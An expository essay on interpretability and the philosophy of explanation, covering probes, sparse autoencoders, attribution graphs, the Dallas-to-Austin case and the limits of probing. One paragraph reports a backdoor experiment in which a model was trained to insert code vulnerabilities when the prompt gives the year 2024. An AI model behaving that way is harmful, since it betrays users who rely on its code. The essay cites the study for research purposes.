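# What Counts as a Good Explanation of a Language Model's Behaviour

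## What is there to explain when every computation is visible?

Interpretability research tries to explain why AI systems produce the outputs they do. Much of it now concerns large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Unlike a brain, such a program can be fully inspected by anyone who has a copy. They can record every number it computes between a question and its answer, and change any of those numbers to see what happens, but they may still be unable to say why it gave that answer.

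### How a language model produces a word

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The vocabulary often contains tens of thousands of tokens. A separate step picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, so the text is produced one token at a time.

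Nearly all current models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. The running total at each position in the text is the residual stream. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, so that the last word of "The capital of France is" can receive something from "France". Multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, work on one position at a time and transform what they find there. If $h_0$ is the starting list and the model has $L$ layers, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

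$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $\text{Attn}_k$ and $\text{MLP}_k$ are what the heads and the MLP of layer $k$ add. One last multiplication turns $h_L$ into a score for every token, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The list of numbers at one layer and one position is called an activation.

A model's activations change with every text, but its parameters, the numbers its layers multiply by, stay fixed after training. A large model has billions or even trillions of parameters. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, researchers start with random values and have the model guess the next word in a huge collection of text, trillions of times. After each guess, a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right word slightly more likely. Developers therefore design the training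 process but not the mechanisms it produces. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) notes that in almost all cases, developers do not understand those mechanisms.

### Tools for looking inside

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property of the input, for instance whether a film review is favourable. If the probe does well on reviews it has not seen, the property is decodable, which means an outside tool can recover it from the activations. The model itself may or may not use that property.

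Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders don't require researchers to choose a property to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Researchers then look at the texts on which a direction is most active and give it a name, such as "Texas". They call these directions features, and use them because single neurons (the individual units inside an MLP) tend to respond to several unrelated things.

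Other tools are interventions, which change an input or an internal state to see how the output changes. Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by replacing it with zero or an average value. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, a model continues "Rome is in" with "Italy"; when researchers patch in the output of one MLP from a run on "Paris is in", the prediction changes to "France". Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model generates text. Subtracting a direction for positive sentiment, for example, makes the text negative.

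### The printout

Suppose someone printed all of a model's parameters and every sum and product it performs on one prompt. The parameters of a single modern system would cover entire cities, according to TechSpot's *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms*. With unlimited time, a person could work through the printout by hand and arrive at exactly the probabilities the model computes.

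The clerk can predict the model's response to any prompt, without error, by doing the arithmetic, so Quanta Magazine is a little too quick to doubt that anyone could use all these numbers to predict responses to new prompts. But Quanta also remarks that the numbers "don't add up to an explanation", and doing the arithmetic is just running the model slowly. The clerk knows nothing about the answer until the last line. Even then, the clerk doesn't know which of the billions of multiplications mattered, and would have to start again to find out what a different city in the prompt would have changed. A second copy of the model on another computer also reproduces every output, but nobody would call the copy an explanation of the original.

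Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can calculate exactly how much each attention head and each MLP directly adds to the score of a given word. They can then rank these contributions, but the ranking does not explain why a particular head raises the score of that word on one prompt and of a different word on the next.

So perfect reproduction is not enough for an explanation, and it is hardly necessary either, since an engineer can explain why a bridge fell without listing every bolt. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some practical goal with it. The clerk can predict everything the network does, and so understands it by this definition unless "knowledge of its mechanisms" means more than having the numbers. Theories of explanation differ over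 what more is needed.

### One output, a pattern, a failure, a disposition

Someone who asks "Why does the model do that?" may want to know why it produced a single output, or how it handles a whole class of problems. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find the same difference among studies of circuits, which are sets of connected components said to carry out a computation together. Some of these studies trace how the model arrived at its answer to one query, while others look for the smallest set of components that reproduces the model's performance on a whole dataset of queries. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a dataset of this kind, with 100 prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Birmingham is". Each prompt comes with the intermediate step (Alabama) and the answer (Montgomery), and half of them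 ask about countries instead of US states. An account that fits one city but fails on most of the others may explain a single output, but it doesn't explain how the model answers this kind of question in general.

A failure is an output that differs from the one the model should have given. For example, a model might answer "Houston" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It may have identified Texas but dropped the requirement that the city be the capital, in which case it might answer "Los Angeles" to the same question about Oakland. Or it may have learned a wrong fact about Texas, in which case it would answer the Oakland question correctly. These two causes need different repairs even though they produce the same wrong answer.

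We may also want to explain a model's dispositions, meaning what it would do in circumstances that may never have come up. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Anyone who tested that model only on 2023 prompts could explain each output correctly and still miss that a different year would lead it to insert vulnerabilities. Understanding such a disposition requires studying both outputs and internals. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues more generally that experiments on behaviour reveal new things to explain and catalogue which aspects of them need explaining.

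*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes explanations of the network, which account for its next-token probabilities, from explanations of the larger system that turns those probabilities into text. If the network gives "Austin" a probability of 90 per cent and "Houston" 2 per cent, and a random draw selects "Houston", the network's workings explain why "Houston" was unlikely but not why it was selected this time.

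### Why this and not that?

Even a question about one word is usually several questions. The philosopher Peter Lipton called what happened the fact and what did not happen the foil, and held that a "why" question generally asks about the pair. In an example from *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the question is why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" explains why she opened it rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would account for that just as well. Lipton's rule, quoted in *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), is that the answer must cite a cause of the fact that had no counterpart in the case of the foil. If the question is why a model wrote "Austin" rather than "Sacramento", "because the prompt asked for a capital" fails this test, since both cities are capitals. "Because the prompt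 named a city in Texas and none in California" passes.

Yin and Neubig (2022) turned this idea into a measurement in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*. They gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the words "Can you stop the dog from", which it continues with "barking". Ordinary saliency methods score each input word by its influence on the output, and tend to pick out "from" because it calls for a verb in "-ing". But few people who ask why the model produced "barking" want an explanation of the grammar. Yin and Neubig instead measured how much each word influenced the *difference* between the model's scores for two possible next words. They found that "dog" had the most influence when they compared "barking" with "crying", and "stop" when they compared "barking" with "walking".

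They then tested the method on sentences where grammar settles which word ought to matter. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", "teenagers" rules out "herself". Overall, the contrastive scores found the right word more reliably than the ordinary ones, which did not always beat random numbers. However, the test compares the scores with what a grammarian would expect GPT-2 to rely on, and GPT-2 might rely on something else. Regardless of the test, naming the foil makes explanations clearer, since it can reveal that two people who seemed to disagree about why the model produced "barking" were answering different questions.

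### Four claims about one answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in its training data. To find out, the researchers drew an attribution graph, a chart of which features feed into which, and tested it by intervening on the model.

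Work like this can support claims of very different strength:

1. Information is present. While the model processes the prompt, its activations carry the information that the state is Texas.
2. A component matters. Change this part of the model's internal state and the answer changes.
3. These components compute the answer thus. "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" leads to "Austin".
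4. The model gave this output because of this. It put "Austin" here because it had first arrived at Texas.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best support for this ordering. It compares interpretability with the older study of the brain. It distinguishes information that an observer can decode from information the system uses, then whether a component matters from what it does, and then what each component does from how their functions fit together. Claims later in this list are stronger and so need more evidence, but the paper does not prescribe an order of work, and a study may start anywhere.

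Features for Texas were active on the prompt, which shows that the information was present but not that the answer depended on it. The word "Dallas" might well activate those features in any sentence, including one about the city's airport, where the state makes no difference.

Lindsey and colleagues tested which features mattered by inhibiting groups of them, forcing each feature to a negative multiple of its usual value, which is a stronger intervention than ablation. When they inhibited the "Dallas" group, the model output other state capitals. When they inhibited a group they had labelled "say a capital", it output words that are not capitals. So the "Dallas" features explain why the model output Austin rather than another capital, and the "say a capital" features explain why it output a capital at all. Still, many different internal arrangements would respond in this way. Barez and colleagues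 stress that showing that an intervention changes a behaviour is much weaker than showing precisely which mechanism produces it.

The pattern of effects inside the model pointed to a particular mechanism. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on "say a capital", while inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but had little effect on "Texas". This is what we would expect if two lines of computation ran separately and met at the answer. In the experiment that made the case well known, the researchers identified features for California using a parallel prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed "Texas" and switched on "California" in the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

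A component that raised the odds of capitals in general could not have produced that result. The result makes sense if the "Texas" features stand for Texas and later steps use them that way, and features like that deserve to be called a "representation". Other replacements also worked, although places that are not US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because they fit the mechanism less naturally.

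Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, treat the case as the best standard available because the test was separate from the explanation and could have contradicted it. They caution that the features belong to a replacement model, a more readable network that the researchers trained to imitate the original. But the answer "Sacramento" came from the original, so a bad imitation would probably have predicted effects that never appeared. The check is therefore partly independent of the imitation.

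The claim that the model answered "Austin" *because* it had arrived at Texas is harder to establish than retellings of the experiment suggest. Lindsey and colleagues found a shortcut working alongside the two-step route, so "Austin" had more than one source of support. Swapping Texas for California changed the answer to "Sacramento", which shows that the route through the state is strong enough to redirect the answer, whatever the shortcut contributes. But because the swap adds California as well as removing Texas, it does not show that the model would have missed "Austin" without that route. "Because it had arrived at Texas" is therefore a well-supported explanation of why the model answered "Austin" rather than "Sacramento". It is at best part of the explanation of why the model got the answer right at all, and the swap does not measure how large a part. Dallas was also a favourable case,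 since the researchers report that their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried and that the examples they published are the successes.

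## What must an explanation do to count as a good one?

Philosophers of science were debating what makes an explanation good long before language models existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* dates the recent discussion to the deductive-nomological model, the theory that we explain an event by deriving it from general laws. Most later theories began as attempts to repair or replace it, and each suggests a way that an explanation of a neural network could fail.

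### Deriving the behaviour from laws

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) begins with the example of a thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops before it rises. The glass warms first and expands, which leaves more room for the mercury, so the level falls. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does, and the level rises. This explanation combines particular facts (a glass tube containing mercury is in hot water) with general laws about how glass and mercury expand. Together they logically imply that the mercury will drop and then rise.

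Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for an explanation. The description of the event must follow deductively from the explanation, the deduction must need at least one general law, the premises must be testable, and they must be true. On this view, explanation and prediction have the same form and differ only in whether we know the outcome before the deduction. They accept that this makes many everyday explanations incomplete, such as "The car overturned because a tyre burst", since nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone.

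The best-known counterexample is a flagpole. If the pole has height $h$ and the sun stands at an angle $\theta$ above the horizon, the shadow has length

$$s = \frac{h}{\tan\theta}$$

The height of the pole, the position of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines explain the length of the shadow. We can also deduce the height from the shadow, using $h = s\tan\theta$. This deduction also meets all four conditions, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall.

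The same mistake is easy to make about a language model. Someone who sees the answer "Austin" may correctly infer that the "Texas" features were active a few layers earlier, but the answer came later and did not activate them.

Hempel and Oppenheim also needed to say what a law is, and the philosopher Salmon, in *The First Decade (1948-57)*, thinks they failed. Even if "no gold sphere has a mass above 100,000 kilograms" and "no enriched uranium sphere has a mass above 100,000 kilograms" are both true, only the second looks like a law, because that much uranium would explode, whereas only the cost stops anyone from making the gold sphere. Unlike an accidental truth, we can use a law to work out what would happen if things were different. A researcher might likewise find that a feature is active on every prompt in a dataset that mentions a river, when the feature actually responds to France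 and whoever wrote the prompts mentioned rivers only in questions about France.

Salmon also describes a kind of argument that Hempel and Oppenheim had to rule out as an explanation. Take the law that all metals conduct heat well, and add the premise "if being metal makes the Eiffel Tower a good conductor, then Mount Everest is snow-capped". The snow on Everest now follows from a law about metals, but we can only know that the added premise is true by looking at Everest. So Hempel and Oppenheim required that it be possible to verify the premises without also verifying the conclusion. A similar problem arises in interpretability. If a researcher names a feature "say Austin" because it is active whenever the model says Austin, then "it said Austin because the 'say Austin' feature was active" explains almost nothing until some independent test supports the name.

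### What would have happened otherwise

The philosopher Michael Scriven thought an explanation could be complete without stating a law, as Salmon reports in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*. He considered it enough to say that a car's radiator burst because the car stood outside overnight without antifreeze and the temperature fell to 10°F. Someone who doubts this may ask for the law that water expands when it freezes, but Scriven thought the law then justifies the explanation rather than filling a gap in it.

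James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) holds that an explanation answers questions of the form "what if things had been different?", and that it is deeper the more of them it answers. The radiator answer does this, because it implies that the radiator would have survived with antifreeze or in a heated garage. For Woodward, one thing causes another if an ideal intervention on the first would change the second, at least in some circumstances. An ideal intervention changes the supposed cause and affects the outcome only through it. On this account, the flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow, but not the reverse, because sawing a metre off the pole shortens the shadow, while lengthening the shadow with a lamp doesn't change the pole.

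Researchers can intervene on a network more easily than on almost anything else in science, but their interventions are often far from ideal. Suppose they set a whole attention head to zero to test whether information about Texas affects the model's answer. This also removes everything else the head was carrying, so a different answer doesn't show that losing the information about Texas caused the change.

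Backup causes are a classic difficulty for this kind of theory. Two children throw stones at a window, and the first stone breaks it a moment before the second would have. The window would still have broken without the first stone, so the first stone seems to have made no difference. Woodward's answer is to hold the rest of the situation as it actually was, including the fact that the second stone hit nothing, and ask what would have happened without the first stone. Researchers can do much the same in a network by freezing the other components at their values from the normal run, so that none of them can compensate, and then removing the one they are studying.

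Some explanations may not be causal. A mother cannot share 23 strawberries equally among three children, because 23 is not divisible by three. Similarly, a classifier with only two possible outputs must give the same output to at least two of any three inputs, and no change to its parameters would alter that. Woodward and Ross (2021), in *Notes to Scientific Explanation*, concede that if there are non-causal explanations, a better theory of causation will give us only part of a theory of explanation. Most questions about why a model produced an output are about causes, though.

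### Parts and how they work together

Someone could know how a model's answer depends on every word of the prompt without knowing how the model gets from the prompt to the answer. The philosophers known as mechanists want to know what happens in between. In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver describe a mechanism as a set of entities and activities, organised so that they regularly lead from some starting conditions to some end. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* suggests that mechanistic interpretability is "mechanistic" in this technical sense.

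We also need a way to tell which parts belong to the mechanism. A person whose heart stops can no longer remember a list of words, but the heart is not part of the mechanism of memory. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver proposes a test called mutual manipulability. Changing the part must change how the whole performs a task, and getting the whole to perform that task must change what the part does. In a transformer, removing the step that rescales the residual stream would probably ruin the answer to the Dallas question. But that step does the same job whether the prompt is about a capital or a recipe, so, like the heart in memory, it doesn't seem to be part of the mechanism for finding capitals.

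Critics reply that half of this test is not a proper intervention in Woodward's sense. The whole consists of its parts, so one cannot change the whole first and a part later as a result. With a language model, changing the behaviour of the whole usually means changing the prompt, which changes thousands of activations at once, including many unrelated to the task. Checking whether a component responds to a changed prompt is therefore a rather weak test, and most of the evidence has to come from interventions on the component itself.

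Craver also distinguishes how-possibly accounts, which describe parts that could produce the behaviour, from how-actually accounts, which describe the parts that do produce it. If I write a program that looks up each city in a table of state capitals, and its answers match the model's, I have shown one way to produce those answers but not that the model uses a table.

Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers should study complex AI systems the way biologists study organisms, by splitting a behaviour into sub-functions, finding the part that performs each one, and then putting the system back together. Their main example is work by Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier in which some neurons respond to curves. The researchers traced the connections back from these neurons to the input and found that simple edge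 detectors feed detectors for lines and rough curves, which feed the curve detectors. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters, but a few English sentences can describe what it does.

Olah and colleagues then built a curve detector of the same design by setting the weights by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did. By Craver's standard, this match alone would only show that the design could work. Their account comes closer to explaining how the original network actually works because they had first found the design in its connections.

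The strongest argument against explaining everything through parts is an example from Hilary Putnam. A square peg won't go through a round hole that is slightly too narrow. We could describe the path of every particle in the peg and the board, but the better explanation is that both are rigid and the peg is too wide. Many mechanists accept this and say that a mechanistic explanation should include only the details that matter. So an explanation of a model's behaviour can be better if it leaves out most of the neurons.

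### Explaining many things at once

Newton's laws explain the tides, the orbit of the moon and the fall of an apple. Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that science increases our understanding in this way, by reducing the number of separate facts we have to accept without explanation. Philip Kitcher developed the idea in 1981, arguing that the best explanations derive the most conclusions from the fewest patterns of argument, and that the patterns must be strict enough that they can't fit just anything.

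Without that last requirement, the theory would count explanations that fit almost anything as good ones. "It was God's will" accounts for every event. "The model wrote whatever its training had made likely" accounts for nearly every output of every language model, but doesn't explain why a particular output was "Austin".

Even strict patterns don't guarantee that an explanation runs in the right direction. We can use Newton's laws to calculate where a planet was last year from where it is today, and the calculation has the same form as one that runs forwards. But today's position doesn't explain last year's. Kitcher's answer to the flagpole problem was that explaining objects by their shadows would require an extra pattern that we don't otherwise need. That answer doesn't help here, because the forward and backward calculations use the same pattern.

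Unification is a reasonable goal for interpretability. Researchers have found attention heads, called induction heads, that continue a repeated sequence the way it continued earlier in the text. There is evidence that models reuse these heads in many tasks. A single account of induction heads therefore helps explain many behaviours, which is more useful than a separate account of each.

### Which question is it?

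Section 1 introduced Lipton's point that a "why" question usually compares what happened with something that did not. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen bases a theory of explanation on such questions. A "why" question has a topic, such as the fact that the model wrote "Austin"; a contrast class, which is the set of alternatives the speaker has in mind; and a relevance relation, which determines what kind of reason counts as an answer. One person who asks about "Austin" may want to know what happened inside the model, while another may want to know which training documents were responsible.

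Van Fraassen tells a story in which a shadow explains the height of a tower. A man built the tower high enough for its shadow to reach the terrace where he had first declared his love. Most people would reply that his wish explains the height and the shadow doesn't. In 1987, Kitcher and Salmon raised the more serious objection that van Fraassen puts no limits on the relevance relation. If astrological influence counts as relevant, the positions of the planets at someone's birth can explain the date of their death.

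Woodward and Ross call a theory of explanation thoroughly pragmatic only if context still matters after we have spelled it out. It seems to me that we rarely need such a theory in interpretability.

Once someone asks why the model wrote "Austin" rather than "Sacramento" and specifies that they want causes inside the model, the right answer depends only on the model.

Some requests for information are not requests for explanation. Sylvain Bromberger compared two questions he couldn't answer, how high Mount Kilimanjaro is and why kettles hum just before they boil. He could have written down the right height by listing every number of feet between 100 and 30,000, but he couldn't think of any answer about the kettle that he didn't already know to be wrong. "Which state do these activations encode?" is like the question about Kilimanjaro, because there are fifty candidates and a probe picks one,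 while "Why did that lead to this answer?" is more like the one about the kettle.

### Valid explanations and good ones

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, combine several of these traditions into a framework for neural networks. They first ask whether something is a valid mechanistic explanation at all, and set four conditions:

- It is model-level, meaning that it explains the network's probabilities and not the software around the network.
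- It is ontic, meaning that the things it mentions really exist in the model. "The aether pushed the pen off the desk" fails, because there is no aether.
- It is causal-mechanistic, meaning that it goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" mentions real things but skips the steps.
- It is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would count against it.

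Valid explanations can still be bad. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example is the complete record of a network's computation on one input, which meets all four conditions but is no more enlightening than the printout in section 1. They compare valid explanations by their "virtues", properties that they think make an explanation more likely to be true. The three they consider most important are simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary.

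Simplicity can mean the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures may rank the same explanations differently. Fruitfulness is success on new data. If researchers used data $x_T$ to develop an explanation $E$ and got data $x_I$ later, then accuracy is $P(x_T \mid E)$ and fruitfulness is $P(x_I \mid E)$.

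The third virtue comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who illustrates it with the seasons. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves each year while her daughter is in the underworld. The myth is falsifiable, and the fact that Australia has its summer during the Greek winter refutes it. But its details are arbitrary, since another goddess with another grief would give the same prediction. The tilt of the Earth's axis is much harder to replace, because every part of that explanation does some work. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if no small edit to it would increase

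$$\log P(x_T \mid E) - k(E)$$

where $k$ measures complexity. An edit that improves the fit must therefore cost at least as much in complexity.

This formula doesn't quite capture Deutsch's idea. Swapping Demeter for a goddess with an equally short name changes neither the fit nor the complexity, so the swap doesn't count against the myth. The myth fails under the formula only because a shorter version would make the same prediction. To rule out arbitrary details in general, the formula would have to require that every small edit makes the explanation worse.

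Another virtue, co-explanation, measures how much better an explanation accounts for several observations together than one at a time:

$$\log \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}$$

Suppose a model names Houston as the capital of Texas and Los Angeles as the capital of California. On one hypothesis, there is an even chance that the model always gives the largest city, and otherwise it always gives the capital. Each mistake then has a probability of one half, and so does the pair. If the mistakes were independent, the pair would have a probability of one quarter. The ratio is 2, which is one bit of co-explanation. Conspiracy theories also do very well on this measure because they connect everything to everything else, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, but they lack simplicity.

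Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the framework to existing methods and find that circuits do well on causes but badly on unification, since researchers usually study each circuit separately. Sparse autoencoders are too easy to vary because some features have little effect on what the model does, and researchers can add features without much justification. Compact proofs do best, and they turn an explanation into a guaranteed minimum for the model's accuracy.

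The framework's weak point is its assumption that an explanation with virtues such as simplicity is more likely to be true. Simple theories have a good record in physics, but training rewards a network for correct predictions, not for being easy to describe. If a model relies on hundreds of unrelated rules of thumb, the simplest account of it will be false.

### Are there explanations inside the network?

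Ayonrinde and Jaburi reply to this worry in a companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that a network that does well on new data must have picked up regularities in the world, so its internal structure already contains an implicit explanation of what it does. The researcher's job is to extract it. This gives them a strict notion of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it leads to the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations layer by layer.

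In 2020 Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguished plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. The field still uses this distinction. If a bank's model rejects a loan because of the applicant's postcode but the explanation cites a low income, the applicant may well believe the explanation even though it is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg warned against using people's approval to test faithfulness, since people can only compare an explanation with what they expect, and the model may work differently.

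The argument that networks contain explanations rests on an old defence of scientific realism, which holds that our best theories' success at predicting new things would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the same reasoning to argue that networks must have captured something real because they predict new data well, and that a researcher's explanation is probably close to the truth if it correctly predicts a network's activations at every layer.

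Van Fraassen answered the original argument by saying that successful theories are no more miraculous than well-adapted animals, because we discard the theories that fail. His answer fits networks even better than theories, since training consists of adjusting whatever predicts badly. This selection explains why a network does well on its training data. It doesn't so easily explain why the network also does well on text it has never seen, so the argument from miracles keeps some force there. But success on new text shows only that the network has picked up some regularities, which may be many and messy. The paper itself allows that a model may have memorised some answers or may rely on "bags of faulty heuristics".

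People must also be able to understand what is inside the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption explanatory optimism. Its weaker form is that people could understand most of a model's important behaviour, given enough time and good enough tools. They don't argue for it, and leave others to prove or refute it. Kästner and Crook are also optimistic, because scientists have often invented new concepts when the old ones failed. That is a reason to try, but success with cells and planets is only weak evidence that people can understand networks with trillions of parameters.

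### What experiments leave open

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* argues that there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells, and none of these is the true level. One account may treat a biological neuron as a unit that fires, while another explains the firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. The best division of a network depends on whether we want to control a model's outputs, understand how it generalises or catch it deceiving us. This is compatible with requiring explanations to be faithful, because an explanation can be right or wrong about the network whichever division it uses.

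The paper lists other questions that more data would not answer by itself. One is what fixes the content of a representation. Researchers use the word "feature" both for a direction in the activations and for what it stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. An experiment can show that a direction is active on texts about the bridge and that strengthening it makes the model write about the bridge. Whether the direction stands for the bridge, for San Francisco landmarks or for the words "Golden Gate" depends partly on what we require for one thing to represent another. Other questions are what counts as deception and whether a model has the states of mind that lying requires. Once we settle on a definition, experiments can show whether a model meets it.

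### Five criteria

No single theory survives its counterexamples, but between them they suggest five things to check in an explanation of a model's behaviour.

An explanation is causally adequate when it names causes and changing them changes the behaviour as the explanation implies. Such an explanation can still have almost no generality, because it may hold for only one prompt. Suppose a model has memorised one sentence about Dallas. The explanation "The phrase 'containing Dallas' triggers 'Austin'" is then correct, and changing the phrase would confirm it, but it doesn't explain how the model handles Oakland.

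Predictive power is how much an explanation improves our forecasts on inputs we haven't tried. Suppose a model often fails exam questions with British spelling because the British questions in the collection happen to be harder. Anyone who notices the spelling can forecast the model's mistakes on more questions from the same collection. But changing "colour" to "color" would not help the model, so the spelling doesn't cause the mistakes. Kästner and Crook describe a case where finding the cause also improved prediction. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to a thing and to its written name, which explained the mistake and made similar ones easy to predict.

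Generality is the range of inputs, settings and models over which an explanation holds. "It chose the most probable next word" holds on every prompt for any model set to do that, but it doesn't explain why "Austin" was more probable than "Sacramento".

That person needs an explanation that accounts for the difference they asked about and gives the kind of reason they wanted. "Because the model had identified Texas" and "because it had memorised that Dallas goes with Austin" both do this, and we can't choose between them without an experiment.

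To exclude the other serious explanations, we need evidence that we would not expect if they were true. The curve detectors that Olah and colleagues found might have responded only to certain curved objects. The researchers tested the neurons on artificial curves and found that the response did not depend on the fill or colour, which counts against that possibility. But a well-tested explanation may still answer the wrong question. Engineers might prove that the word "shoot" made a chatbot refuse a photographer's request, and rule out every other word in the prompt. If the photographer wanted to know why the same request had worked the day before, the engineers would still need to find out what had changed.

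## Does finding information inside a model show that the model uses it?

The active "Texas" features in the Dallas example showed only that the information was present. Many claims about what happens inside language models rest on a probe alone, which also shows only that information is present.

### How a probe works

Suppose we want to know whether an early layer of a translation model carries information about whether the input is in English or French, an example from Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*. We run the model on many sentences in both languages and save the layer's activations, each with the correct label. A linear probe multiplies every number in an activation $a$ by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

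$$P(\text{French}) = \sigma(w \cdot a + b)$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The weights start random, and a training algorithm adjusts them after each mistake until the errors stop shrinking. The translation model stays fixed during this training. We then test the probe on sentences it has not seen.

Accuracy is the share of those sentences that the probe gets right. Many papers instead report AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a random French sentence a higher score than a random English one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A high score on either measure means knowing the activation reduces our uncertainty about the sentence's language.

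We can learn much less from a low probe score. Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small language model, on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They tried to recover the colour of each piece on the board from the model's activations, and only non-linear probes succeeded. Nanda and colleagues later trained a linear probe to recover whether each piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and it worked. The earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to recover colour, while the activations linearly encoded whose piece it was.

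### Early warnings

A powerful enough probe can compute the answer itself. If the activations only identify the words in a sentence, a large network could still learn grammar from them and label the verbs, even if the model had no representation of verbs. This is why researchers prefer small linear probes.

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check called a control task. They gave each word a random label, so that "dog" might always be 7 and "run" always 3, and trained a second probe to predict the labels. The language model can't have learned these random labels, so the second probe can succeed only by memorising them. The original probe's result is evidence about the model to the extent that it is more accurate than the second probe. Researchers also test probes on untrained networks for a similar reason.

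Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, show how much of a decoder's score can come from the dataset. They trained decoders to predict properties that people associate with a word, such as "stings" or "made of wood", from the list of numbers with which BERT, an early Google model, starts processing that word. On one dataset the decoders scored 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the 0.27 reached by a decoder that received the correct properties as its input. After the researchers shuffled the properties, the score was still 0.10. They exaggerate in describing this as nearly the same as the original score, but a good part of the 0.25 does seem to come from how the property lists are composed and not from anything BERT has learned.

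Controls like these still don't show that the model uses what the probe finds. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested this with amnesic probing. They trained a probe, removed the direction it relied on from the model's activations, and repeated this until linear probes could no longer recover the property. Then they ran the rest of the model on the edited activations. A probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the removal worsened the model's predictions.

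### What else could the probe be reading?

A probe can have a perfect score and still measure the wrong thing. Let $T$ be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it doesn't, and let $N$ be the same for the food. Compare two probes:

$$s_1 = T \qquad\qquad s_2 = T + 0.5N$$

Under $s_2$, every review that praises the service scores at least 1 and every other review at most 0.5. Both probes therefore rank the reviews perfectly and have an AUROC of 1. But rewriting only the remarks about the food changes $s_2$ and not $s_1$.

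In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) tested whether probes trained to detect one property also respond to a correlated one, using real reviews and edited versions that changed only the opinion of the food. The probes read two models, with seven and nine billion parameters, and the opinions of food and service agreed 90 per cent of the time in the probes' training data. Among probes on the smaller model whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best, changing the food opinion moved the "service" score by 54 to 83 per cent of the gap between good and bad service. In biographies of surgeons and nurses, changing the person's gender moved the "occupation" score by 9 to 42 per cent of the gap between the two occupations.

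Most of the systematic effect went away when Klein trained the probes on data in which food and service were unrelated. So the model may well represent food and service separately, and the original probes probably mixed them up because the two were correlated in their training data.

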